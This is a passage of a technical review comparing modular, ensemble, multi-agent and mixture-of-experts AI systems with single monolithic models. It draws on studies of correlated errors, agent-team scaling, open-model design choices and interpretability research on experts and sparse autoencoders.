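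Random guessing is a weak baseline because almost all models tend to choose certain wrong answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline that accounts for how often other models agree on a wrong answer to the same question. It also separates joint failure, the chance that both models are wrong when at least one is, from error agreement, the chance that they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In the example with two independent models, joint failure is 0.09/0.51, or about 18%. A perfect selector's score depends only on how often all the models fail. A vote is also less accurate when error agreement is high, because two identical wrong answers appear to confirm each other.

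Shared errors also affect systems in which one model judges the others. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct.

### Pools of different models

Marjanović, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems*, tested how much of a model pool's potential a real system can use. They had 23 models answer three sets of difficult science questions five times each. The models came from six families and had between 2 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. They assembled pools in eight ways, including by size, accuracy, family and diversity of answers. They then combined the models in each pool using a router trained on 15,500 questions, a majority vote, or a language model that judged the answers.

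As the pools grew, the perfect selector's score rose, but the real systems usually scored below the best model in the pool. The voting and judging systems did so despite using much more computation. A pool of 20 models produced 100 answers to each question, compared with five from the best model alone.

Repeated answers from one model worked better. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the best single-model score rose from 29.4% with one answer to 32.2% with a vote over five answers, and to 36.5% when the judge chose among five. Pools from a single family also did relatively well, though many of them just had smaller losses. Mixing families produced a few gains. For example, judging a pool of the most accurate models added about 2 points on a set of olympiad-style questions.

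The most accurate models tended to solve the same questions, so the router could gain little by switching between them. Adding specialists didn't provide the expected variety. Marjanović and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with a physics specialist and a chemistry specialist built on the same base model. The generalist did better in every science domain, most clearly in physics and chemistry. The questions that only a specialist could answer were spread about evenly over all the domains. Comparing specialists and generalists of different architectures gave a similar result.

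This test covers only a few small specialists, and the physics model was designed to assist cosmologists, so general physics questions may not suit it. The results don't contradict the earlier experiments in which reinforcement learning greatly improved specialists in their own domains. Still, they mean a developer who downloads a "chemistry model" should test it on chemistry before routing requests to it.

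*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports better results for mixed systems. At matched compute, groups of different models outperformed groups of copies in nearly all tests, and adding more copies soon stopped helping. Giving the copies different personas also improved results. These findings can be consistent with those of Marjanović and colleagues, because a mixed group can outperform copies of an average model and still perform worse than its own best member. Marjanović and colleagues also note that some earlier successes used only a few base models.

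### Averaging against one larger model

A mixed pool can lose because some of its members are weak. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging the predictions of similar models. The averaged prediction has a lower loss than the members do on average, and the difference, which they call the spread, is larger when the members disagree more. An ensemble is worthwhile only if its spread is larger than the improvement from spending the same budget on one bigger model.

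Take S models with N parameters each, and compare them with one model that has SN parameters and the same training data. The two options have the same total parameters and roughly the same training and inference compute. The ensemble wins if

(1 − 1/S) c N^−γ > a (1 − S^−α) N^−α

The left side is the benefit of averaging, and the right side is the benefit of a larger model. The constants c, γ, a and α come from fits to measured losses. In one family of models, γ was about 0.16 and α about 0.25. Making those models ten times larger reduces the benefit of averaging by 31% and the benefit of a larger model by 44%, so ensembles become more competitive as the models grow.

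At the sizes tested, most ensembles performed worse than the single model at a matched budget. The fitted laws predict that pairs will eventually do better, but they don't give a useful date or size. For one family, at equal training compute, the predicted crossover is between 20 billion and 750 billion parameters per member. For another, at equal data and total parameters, it is between 2.9 trillion and 1.6 quadrillion.

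On specialized text, such as chess games, music notation, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs, the spread was often several times larger, and many ensembles beat the single model. The comparison didn't include models trained specifically for those domains, so it can't show whether an ensemble of general-purpose models is the best use of the budget there.

Ensemble members also differ less when they share part of their training. According to the fitted law, two models that share the first half of their training have about 63% less spread than two independent models, and two that share 90% have about 82% less. When the members differed only in small adapters on a shared base, their spread was another two to four times smaller. Specialists need a common starting model if a developer wants to merge their weights, but a common start makes an ensemble of them less useful. Real specialists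 could lose less spread, because the branches in this experiment continued on the same data in a different order.

Rewarding the models for disagreeing during training didn't solve the problem. In four tests, the reward more than doubled the spread between them, but the individual models became worse by nearly as much as the ensemble improved.

### Teams of agents

Chains and delegation matter most for agents, which are models that repeatedly reason, use a tool and read the result. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of task, model and team design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Most teams consisted of copies of one model. In the table, independent agents work alone and the system joins their outputs without comparing them. In the delegating team, a lead agent assigns the work and checks the results.

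| Tasks | One agent's success rate | Change with independent agents | Change with a delegating lead agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The changes are relative, so +80.8% in finance is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. Teams whose agents debated each other gained 74.5% in finance, 9.2% in web research and 5.6% on office tasks, but lost 41.5% in planning. Across all tasks and team designs, the average change was −0.3%.

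The agents' records show the reasons for the two extremes. In finance, one agent could study news and regulation, another company filings and a third the effect on operations, at the same time. A single agent searched these sources in turn and covered less. In the planning tasks, a single agent might look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three steps. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Dividing the work this way used up the team's budget on messages.

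Teams also used tokens less efficiently. The delegating team's average success rate nearly matched a single agent's (46.3% and 46.6%), but its success per token was less than a third as high. A hybrid design, which added direct messages between the workers, achieved about a fifth of the single agent's success per token. Kim, Gu and colleagues describe the token budgets as matched, yet these figures imply that the delegating team used about three times as many tokens. Some of the gain in finance may therefore come from extra computation, which also makes the losses in planning look worse.

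The researchers also suggest as a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. The table fits this only loosely. For example, the debating team improved on office tasks even though a single agent already solved 62.9% of them. With only six sets of tasks, it is hard to separate the effect of a high starting score from other differences, such as how easily the work divides. The statistical effect behind the rule was no longer significant when the researchers allowed for this small number.

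A smaller test mixed strong and weak models on web research. Delegating teams of mixed models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the strong model. Debating teams gained 2.0 points, largely because of their stronger members. In delegating teams, strong workers helped more than a strong leader. None of the models had been trained as a specialist for its role, so the experiment doesn't rule out benefits from specialized weights.

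### Equal budgets for thinking

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) controlled the budget more directly. They set a limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model generates while reasoning, and divided it among the agents in each team. Each question required several facts in succession. The table shows average accuracy over four models and two question sets.

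| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Chain | Debate | Several answers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

A limit of 100 tokens is too low for useful reasoning. At limits of 500 tokens or more, the single agent had the highest average. However, with the strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate usually led by a few points on the harder set of questions. The control was imperfect because a limit doesn't force a model to use all its tokens and Gemini's own token counts are approximate.

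Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the first agent can see, and M the message it passes on. Since M comes from C, it can't contain more information about Y than C does:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

An agent that makes perfect use of C therefore gains nothing from a summary of it. This conclusion depends on the other agents contributing no knowledge of their own, which is true of copies of one model but not of a specialist whose weights hold facts the first model never learned.

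Their error counts also show how often copies of the same model fail on the same questions. On 1,175 of the harder questions, Qwen3-30B-A3B answered 305 correctly as a single agent and 269 as a chain. A selector that always picked the correct answer when either setup produced one would have answered 365 correctly, or 31%, compared with about 43% if the two setups' errors had been independent.

Real models use long contexts imperfectly. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context's tokens with random ones, the chain outperformed the single agent. When they added irrelevant sentences, the single agent stayed ahead, but by a smaller margin.

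*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives a simple model of this trade-off, in which a single agent makes more errors as its context fills up, while a team loses some accuracy at every handoff. As an invented example, suppose a fresh agent has a 1% chance of error on a step, and the chance rises by 0.1 percentage points with each earlier step in its context. A team that uses a new agent for every step avoids this rise, but each handoff adds 1 percentage point to the chance of error on the next step. The single agent then makes fewer errors on average on tasks under 20 steps, and the team makes fewer on tasks longer than that. If the single agent's error rate levelled off at 1.8%, the team would never do better. The paper also cites researchers who completed a million-step task without an error by dividing it into single steps, far beyond what any single agent has managed.

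Pooled results slightly favour single agents. *PACE* (2026) combines hundreds of comparisons from different studies, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Multi-agent systems scored 0.032 lower on average than one agent that answered once, and 0.051 lower than methods that sampled from a single agent. With thinking tokens or rounds of work held equal, the gap was 0.012. One study supplied 180 of the 358 comparisons behind the 0.032 gap, which shrinks to 0.010 when every study counts equally. Although these averages are close to zero, results differ widely between tasks, as the finance and planning results show.

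Adding more copies brings diminishing returns. A standard formula shows why. If N agents' errors have an average correlation of r, their vote has about as much independent evidence as

N/(1 + (N − 1)r)

separate agents. With r = 0.3, ten agents are worth 2.7 independent ones, and no number of agents is worth more than 3.3. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) fits a more flexible law, in which some teams reach a hard ceiling and others continue to gain slowly, so that a developer can estimate the useful size from a small trial.

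Accuracy can also fall as more copies of a model are added. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), teams typically improved up to a certain size and then got worse. On logic problems, going from one copy of Llama-3.1-70B to eight reduced accuracy by 27%. Total token use rises whether or not accuracy improves. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent at around eight agents, but their total use kept growing with team size.

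### Specialist models for structured data

The case for different models is stronger when they process different kinds of data. For example, the order of the rows in a table usually has no meaning, but a language model reads them in sequence and may answer differently if they are rearranged. Specialist architectures can guarantee the same answer for any order. Others build in the connections of a network or the shape of a molecule.

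Rezaee (2026), in *The Illusion of Replacement*, reviewed 186 papers on nine kinds of data, including tables, graphs, time series, chemistry and protein structure, and found no evidence that language models can generally replace specialist models. Language models were competitive when there were few training examples, and on graphs of facts with informative text labels. Elsewhere, apparent ties often had another explanation, such as the language model having already seen the test data or another program having done the calculation.

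Tan and colleagues removed the language model from three well-known forecasting systems. The remaining systems were far smaller and up to a thousand times faster to train and run, yet they predicted as well or better. Fatemi and colleagues described the same graphs to a language model in different wordings, and its accuracy changed by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. A model that had fully worked out the graph's structure would depend less on the wording.

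The advantage doesn't always come from narrow training. TabPFN, a leading model for tables, contains no language model, but it learned from a very large variety of synthetic tasks. If the data is suitably prepared, it also works on time series and some graph problems. This breadth across numerical tasks suggests that the form of the input can matter more than the number of tasks a model learns.

According to Rezaee, language models are often most effective when they call specialist tools or write code that runs them. The model then delegates to a part with different abilities rather than to a copy of itself. This also avoids much of the overlap that Marjanović and colleagues found, since their physics and chemistry specialists were language models much like the generalist.

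Rezaee selected the papers alone. The review includes papers from as far back as 2016, so newer language models may do better than some of those it covers. The review ends by proposing a controlled experiment to measure the remaining gap. Even if the gap narrows, a specialist can still be the more efficient choice. Many of these models are tiny compared with a language model, so a developer can add one for each kind of data without adding much to the system's total parameter count.

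## What developers deploy and what has been predicted

The largest developers have had to choose a design without controlled experiments at their own scale. Their choices are another kind of evidence, and they are similar across the leading open models of 2026 (models whose weights anyone can download). Most of the biggest are MoEs, and developers release each one as a single general-purpose model. Developers also commonly use specialist models, but mainly during training, so users don't interact with them.

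### The leading open models

MoE was not the obvious choice a few years ago. Meta's researchers chose a dense model for Llama 3 in 2024 "to maximize training stability" (quoted in Interconnects' *OLMoE and the hidden simplicity in training better foundation models*). Meta switched to MoE with Llama 4 a year later. Deng (2026), in *From Mixtral to Kimi K3*, describes how open MoEs grew from Mixtral (about 47 billion parameters) to DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion) and then to Kimi K3.

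Four recent models share the sparse design but differ in how their developers taught them several skills after pretraining:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | How the developer combined skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Trained specialists, then distilled them into one model |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | Trained specialists, then distilled them into one model |
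| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | Trained one model on several goals jointly |
| K2-Horizon flagship | 375 billion | 23 billion | Trained specialists, merged their weights, then fine-tuned |

A.X K2 is a very large model from SK Telecom, a South Korean telecommunications company. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), its reinforcement learning covers instruction following, human preferences, tool use and safety under one shared reward framework. So at least one developer still uses joint training at this stage for a model of this size.

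*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six models, unrelated to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, from the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The team trained five copies of the flagship separately, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while knowing when to abstain. Merging the five took a few minutes and kept most of each specialist's gains. But the merged model then needed more than eight days of fine-tuning to fix gaps found in testing, such as trouble with unfamiliar formats for controlling agents.

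The family is divided by hardware. The smallest model, with 0.9 billion parameters, is for phones, the 3.7- and 7-billion-parameter models are for consumer computers, and the flagship is for servers with several chips. All six are generalists. A user with a small machine gets a weaker generalist, whereas a fully modular family would offer a mathematics or coding model of the same size.

Two of the six allow an unusually close comparison because the team trained a dense model and an MoE on the same 22 trillion tokens, with almost the same total parameters (35 billion and 37 billion). The MoE used a seventh as many active parameters and, by the usual estimate, about a seventh of the training compute, yet it matched the dense model or came within a few points of it on every benchmark. The MoE's attention layers had a new kind of gate that the dense model lacked, which may have helped it. The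 result agrees with the smaller scaling experiments that matched storage and data.

### Why Marin and Ai2 chose MoE

Most companies give little explanation for their designs. Two open projects, Marin and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), have published much more of their reasoning.

Marin is an open-development lab at Open Athena. In *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, Wojdyla (2026) gives the usual reasons for using mixture-of-experts models: they have more capacity for the same amount of compute, and they can be trained on more text. Wojdyla adds that the practical benefit depends on communication between chips and on how efficiently the software runs.

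*Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that an MoE with 129 billion parameters had a theoretical 6.7-fold speedup over Marin's dense recipe. On the chips the lab used, the speedup was 3.6-fold, which is still large. A later Marin MoE called Snowball, with 67 billion total and 2 billion active parameters, beat the lab's earlier 32-billion-parameter dense model on the tests that Marin had published for the dense model. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) puts Snowball's training compute at a tenth of the older model's. Some of that improvement probably comes from a year's progress in data and methods, and Snowball takes twice as much storage as the dense model.

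Hardware and a deadline determined the details of Marin's largest model, which has 535 billion parameters and uses 23 billion per token. The lab first planned 360 billion, the most it could train efficiently within one rack of chips. It reached 535 billion by keeping each expert on its own chip and sending the tokens there. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes the goal as the best possible model by December from 768 chips that became available in July. Each week the team asked whether another week of tuning would produce a better model by the deadline than launching immediately. Keeping the chips busy in practice mattered more than how much the architecture learned per operation or how fast it ran after training. The model finished pretraining on November 5, after 18 trillion tokens.

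Ai2's earlier Olmo models were mainly dense. In *Introducing Olmo-core 3*, Wiggers (2026) presents a new system for training MoEs as part of the next generation of Olmo, and says the cost of training shuts out many academic researchers and smaller labs. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) give extra capacity as the main reason for using MoEs, as Marin does.

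Tao and colleagues also found that their old software wasted much of this advantage. When they added experts and kept the active size fixed, training slowed, although the useful work per token had hardly changed. The slowdown came from storing weights, synchronizing gradients and updating parameters, which all depend on the total size. They call this a capacity tax and rebuilt most of the training system to reduce it. The new system has trained configurations of up to 1.2 trillion parameters on 512 chips.

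Ai2 is preparing to train its main models jointly, although its researchers also developed FlexOlmo, the system in which data owners train experts separately. Akshita Bhagia and Jacob Morrison, who contributed to that line of work, also co-authored the new training system, in which the router and experts learn together. The team chose not to start its MoEs from copies of a trained dense model because an earlier Ai2 study had found that the early advantage faded over a longer run. None of this counts against FlexOlmo for hospitals or publishers that can't pool their data.

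### What closed models don't reveal

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the parameter counts or architectures of their main models. Google has described Gemini 2.5 as a sparse MoE but hasn't published its size or number of experts. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in 2025, are MoEs, but GPT-5 and its successors may not be.

Consultants and bloggers estimate the architectures that developers don't disclose. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, acknowledges that OpenAI hasn't disclosed the architecture of GPT-5.5 and infers one from the model's speed and behaviour. Such inferences are weak because price and speed also depend on the chips, on how many requests the company processes together and on its profit margin. A single product name can also cover several models, so an outsider can't tell whether two answers came from the same weights.

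The closed models therefore can't count for either side, although they include some of the most capable systems in use.

### Helper models and routers

Developers keep changing what they combine in one model and what they split across several. In April 2025 the Chinese developer Alibaba released Qwen3 models that could either reason at length or answer at once. Three months later it separated the two modes into different models, saying that this gave better quality. In August DeepSeek-AI, which had offered separate chat and reasoning models, put both modes into DeepSeek-V3.1. A.X K2 also combines them. Since two competent teams made opposite choices within weeks of each other, the best choice probably depends on the training recipe.

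DeepSeek-V4 also absorbed some smaller parts. Before a chatbot answers, the service has to make a few quick decisions, such as whether to search the web. A small helper model usually makes them, so both it and the main model have to read the whole conversation. DeepSeek-AI gave V4 a special token for each decision. The service adds the right token to the end of the conversation, and the main model makes the decision using the internal results it has already computed. This shortens the wait for users and leaves developers with one fewer model to maintain.

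A specialist that is cheap to run can therefore still raise the total cost, because it can't share work with the model beside it. The saving from using V4 instead of a helper depends little on which one makes better decisions.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it divided ChatGPT's work between separate models, a fast one for most questions and a slower reasoning model for hard ones. A router chose between them based on the type of conversation, its difficulty, the need for tools, and explicit requests to think hard. OpenAI trained the router partly on cases where users had switched models by hand. Once users reached their usage limits, smaller versions of the models took over. Chief executive Sam Altman said that within days, the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%.

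OpenAI said from the start that the arrangement was temporary and that it planned to combine the abilities in a single model. In September it announced that it would also route conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model. In December 2025, as WIRED reported in *OpenAI Rolls Back ChatGPT's Model Router System for Most Users*, OpenAI stopped automatic routing for people on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. They got the fast model by default but could still choose reasoning themselves. Reasoning takes longer and costs more, so a router that always picks the more accurate model can still make the product worse for someone who wants a quick reply.

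Anthropic routes some requests for a different reason. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), it announced a general release of Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model.

OpenAI's router separated easy requests from hard ones, and Anthropic's separates requests that trigger a safeguard from the rest. Neither divides work by subject, and the models they route to are all generalists. These products are modular systems, but they are not evidence that a mathematics specialist and a translation specialist would together outperform one model that does both.

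### Why adoption is weak evidence

The number of MoEs at the top of the market does not settle the question, because the developers copied from each other. A.X K2 and DeepSeek-V3 both have 61 layers, represent each token with 7,168 numbers, and run eight of 256 experts per layer plus a shared one. SK Telecom, which built A.X K2, lists DeepSeek's work among the designs it drew on. The K2 Team took the depth, width and attention heads of its larger dense models from Alibaba's Qwen3. Marin deliberately stayed close to published designs so that its first large reinforcement-learning runs could use what others had learned. Such copying is sensible engineering, but it makes the labs' results correlated, so ten labs with similar models provide much less evidence than ten independent results would.

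Available chips also shape the designs. SK Telecom had 512 chips for about 70 days and calculated the total size of A.X K2 from that limit. It chose 256 experts partly because powers of two divide evenly among chips. If the next generation of hardware had much less memory or much slower links between chips, developers might well choose fewer experts, even though nothing about how models learn would have changed.

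Developers also choose designs for practical reasons that benchmark tables leave out. SK Telecom favoured fast inference over the design that would learn most from its training compute. Meta chose a dense Llama 3 because it wanted a training run that wouldn't fail. DeepSeek-AI wanted shorter waits and fewer models to maintain. All of these choices can be correct without being evidence of which design gains more ability as the number of tasks grows.

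Developers also rarely train the rejected design at full size, so there is usually no direct comparison. The K2 Team's matched pair and Marin's measured speedup are therefore stronger evidence than a long list of adopters, though both concern sparse computation. Adoption shows that very large developers can make either joint or separate training work, but not which is better.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

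People who expect one large network to scale better often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton reviewed the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In each field, researchers made early gains by building their own understanding of the problem into their systems. As computers got faster, systems that relied on search or learning overtook these earlier ones.

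Applied to modular systems, the essay predicts that boundaries drawn by people, such as one between mathematics and code, will eventually perform worse than boundaries a system learns for itself, though the essay doesn't address whether tasks should share weights. MoE pretraining fits this prediction well, since the router mostly learns where to send each token. Post-training fits it badly, since the developers of K3, V4 and the K2-Horizon flagship all listed domains by hand and trained a specialist for each.

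Sutton's supporters can answer that this is the early phase the essay describes, and that its prediction, qualified by "ultimately", has no deadline. A fair test would compare hand-designed and learned divisions at several compute budgets. If the hand-designed ones kept or widened their lead as compute grew, that would count against Sutton's prediction. The hand-designed division did better on the artificial tasks of Mittal and colleagues, but no one has yet run the test at the scale of current models.

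The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote the best-known reply to Sutton, *A Better Lesson* (2019). Brooks pointed out that image-recognition networks succeeded partly because people had designed them to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in a picture. On this view, the networks still relied on human knowledge, which was now built into their architecture. Brooks also objected that ever more computation takes money and energy. Both points still hold. Engineers designed the attention layers, load balancing and expert sizes of every model in the table, and limited hardware determined much of the rest. However, hardly any of that design contains knowledge about a particular subject, which is the kind of knowledge Sutton thought would stop helping.

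### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler made a more direct case for separation in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to arrive as a growing range of services, each doing a bounded task with bounded resources. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could eventually cover any task without a single general agent pursuing its own goals.

Drexler's argument would have done poorly as a forecast about weights, because translation, programming and tool use now come from the same network, and the companies that sell AI models put most of their effort into making that network broader. But evidence that monolithic models perform well doesn't refute the argument, which concerned goals and tasks more than parameters. He explicitly allows that a translation service might need broad knowledge of the world yet only translate. One set of weights can serve as many bounded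 services, and a company that calls the same model separately to plan, write and check code organises work roughly as he described.

Evidence that open-ended agents do valuable work better than any arrangement of bounded services would count against Drexler's forecast. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues that a system that chooses its own actions can decide what to look up, what to compute and what to try next, so it should learn faster and earn more than one that waits for instructions at each step. This is the strongest objection to Drexler, and developers have moved toward agents. The K2 Team trained its flagship especially for long tasks in which the model acts by itself, and SK Telecom also built A.X K2 for agents. These agents still mostly start from a person's request and stop when they finish. Drexler seems to have underestimated how much developers would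 want general agents, but it is still unclear whether such agents will replace bounded services or mainly work inside them.

### NVIDIA's case for small models

The most specific of the three forecasts comes from Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues at NVIDIA, in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025). They define a small model as one that runs fast enough to serve one user on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant mostly models under 10 billion parameters. Agents often call a language model for narrow, repetitive tasks, such as filling in a form or choosing a tool. The researchers argue that small models are good enough for most of these calls, easier to adapt, and cheaper.

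They also propose a way to make this transition. A developer records an agent's calls, groups similar ones, fine-tunes a small model for each group, and keeps a large model for the rest. They estimate that small models could handle between 40% and 70% of the calls in three open-source agents. This forecast is about fully modular systems.

If small models can do the work at a much lower price, companies with plenty of recorded calls should be switching to them. Continuing to send routine calls to general models would count against the forecast. Testing the forecast properly requires counts of agent calls by model size, which companies rarely publish.

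The K2-Horizon family offers some indirect evidence that small models are better suited to single calls than to running a whole job, which is close to how Belcak and colleagues would use them. Its 7-billion-parameter model outperformed open models of similar size on most benchmarks and did especially well at repairing software. But extensive training on long tasks made the small models prone to getting stuck in loops, and the team had to add another stage of training to deal with it.

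The critics' best argument is economic, and the NVIDIA researchers set out part of it. A central service that handles requests from thousands of users keeps its chips busy, while a set of specialists leaves some chips idle whenever demand shifts. Sparse models strengthen the argument because they use only some of their parameters for each token. Belcak and colleagues estimate that serving a 7-billion-parameter model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as serving one with 70 to 175 billion, but K2-Horizon's flagship activates only about 3.4 times as many parameters per token as the family's 7-billion-parameter model. The flagship still needs far more memory, which rules it out on a phone or laptop but matters less in a busy data centre. The case for small specialists is therefore strongest on users' own devices and weaker in data centres, where companies can share one large MoE among many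 customers.

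## Interpretability studies of shared and separated networks

Being able to name FlexOlmo's news expert and delete it cleanly doesn't explain what the expert does with a particular sentence. Interpretability researchers look for parts of a network whose activity matches a recognizable concept, then change those parts to see whether the output changes as expected. A good explanation of a part predicts both when it will be active and what the model will do without it.

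### Superposition

The smallest candidate for a module is a single neuron, but neurons in large networks often respond to several unrelated things. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues proposed an explanation called superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction across many neurons.

Suppose a layer uses two neurons to represent three features, A, B and C. Their directions can be (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The next layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activity and that feature's direction. When only A is present, the activity is (1, 0), so the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. If the next layer ignores negative values, it correctly detects only A. When A and B are both present, the activity is (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for A and B each fall to 0.5.

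Features that rarely occur together, such as those from unrelated tasks, can share neurons with few errors. For example, a network can store French verbs and Python indentation in the same neurons. This sharing helps a monolithic model fit many tasks into one set of parameters, but it also makes the model's neurons hard to interpret.

### Sparse autoencoders and their limits

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to separate the features again. Researchers record the activity x of one layer over a large body of text and train the autoencoder to rebuild x from a much longer list of numbers, z. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, use this version:

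z = TopK(W_enc(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the offsets b and c to reduce the squared difference between x and x̂. TopK keeps the few largest numbers and sets the rest to zero, so the autoencoder represents each token with only a few features. A person or a language model then reads the passages where a feature is most active and names the feature.

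The names given to an autoencoder's features can look convincing even when it has missed most of the true features. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9% of them, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. On real models, they compared trained autoencoders with versions whose feature directions or activity they had restricted to random values. The random versions scored 0.87 on interpretability and 0.73 on editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for the trained ones.

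*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports that when Paulo and Belrose trained the same autoencoder from different random starts, only about 30% of features recurred. Other researchers found that plain logistic regression detected concepts better than classifiers built on autoencoder features.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) partly defends sparse autoencoders. A model may store a concept along a curve, for example by arranging the days of the week in a circle, and many different sets of features can cover the same curve. Two autoencoders could then learn entirely different features and still both describe the concept correctly. This would explain the instability between runs, but not why random features score almost as well. It would also make single features poor units for explaining a model. Findings based on sparse autoencoders therefore need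 support from tests that change the network itself.

### What individual experts respond to

In an MoE, each expert runs on only some of the tokens, so it may need less superposition than a dense layer. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested this on 12 dense and MoE models with 58 concepts, including parts of speech and kinds of code. For each concept, they trained a classifier that used only k neurons. With k = 1, it succeeds only if a single neuron tracks the concept. The experts' advantage over dense layers was largest at k = 1, and neurons tracked single concepts most clearly in the sparsest MoEs. OLMoE-1B-7B, an open MoE with 7 billion total parameters, also did better than a dense model of the same total size.

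However, the search gave the MoEs an advantage. For each concept, the researchers kept the best result from any layer of a dense model, or from any expert in any layer of an MoE, so the MoEs had many more chances at a good result. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it.

Herbst and colleagues then had a language model label whole experts, using the 20 passages where each contributed most. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and one in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the administrative geography of Iran. A second language model used the labels to distinguish ten passages where an expert was active from ten where other experts were active. Most labels scored above 0.8 on F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, although marking every passage as active would score 0.67.

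As a further check, the researchers used the labels of 30 OLMoE experts to write new prompts and predict a word that each expert should promote. In most cases, the expert was among the eight largest direct contributors to that word in its layer. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer on each token, so ranking in the top eight mostly shows that the router selected the expert. The researchers did not disable any experts in this test.

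Lasy and colleagues describe OLMoE's experts quite differently, as having some thematic unity but also handling many unrelated things. They used sparse autoencoder features to predict when the router would select each expert in OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b. They then sorted the 20 most predictive features for each expert by meaning, using about 50 possible groups. If an expert had a single topic, all 20 features would fall into one group. They fell into about 11 on average, compared with about 17 for random assignment.

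The proposed explanation is that unrelated topics rarely occur together, so one expert can handle several of them with little interference. Neurons can share features for the same reason. The two studies may disagree because examining the 20 passages where an expert contributes most can reveal one clear use but miss many weaker ones.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, measured what the experts produce instead of how often the router selects them. An MoE layer adds up its experts' outputs u_j with router weights g_j. The strength of an active autoencoder feature i therefore splits exactly into one part per expert plus a constant:

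f_i = Σ g_j (w_i · u_j) + b_i

where w_i is the direction that the autoencoder uses to detect the feature. In one layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest contributor supplied 51% of the experts' positive contributions to a feature on average, although the largest router weight averaged only 23%. Across three layers, between 85% and 93% of about a million features had one or two experts that each supplied at least a fifth of the contributions.

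A language model sorted that layer's experts into 11 domains, including code and mathematics. Within code, one expert mainly handled Java and another handled front-end web pages. But each expert was a main contributor to about 9,000 features on average, so a label such as "Java" leaves out a great deal. The calculation shows which expert produced a feature, but not whether the model's answer depended on it.

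### Experts that every subject uses

Some studies of routing find hardly any specialization by subject. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sorted MMLU questions into nine subjects and recorded the routing in three MoEs. On average, two subjects shared about 87% of their most-used experts. In the layers the researchers examined most closely, a "standing committee" of two to five experts received 30% to 70% of the router's weight. By default, they recorded the weights only at the last token of each question. In a multiple-choice test, that token may be the same for every subject, so some of the overlap may come from the format.

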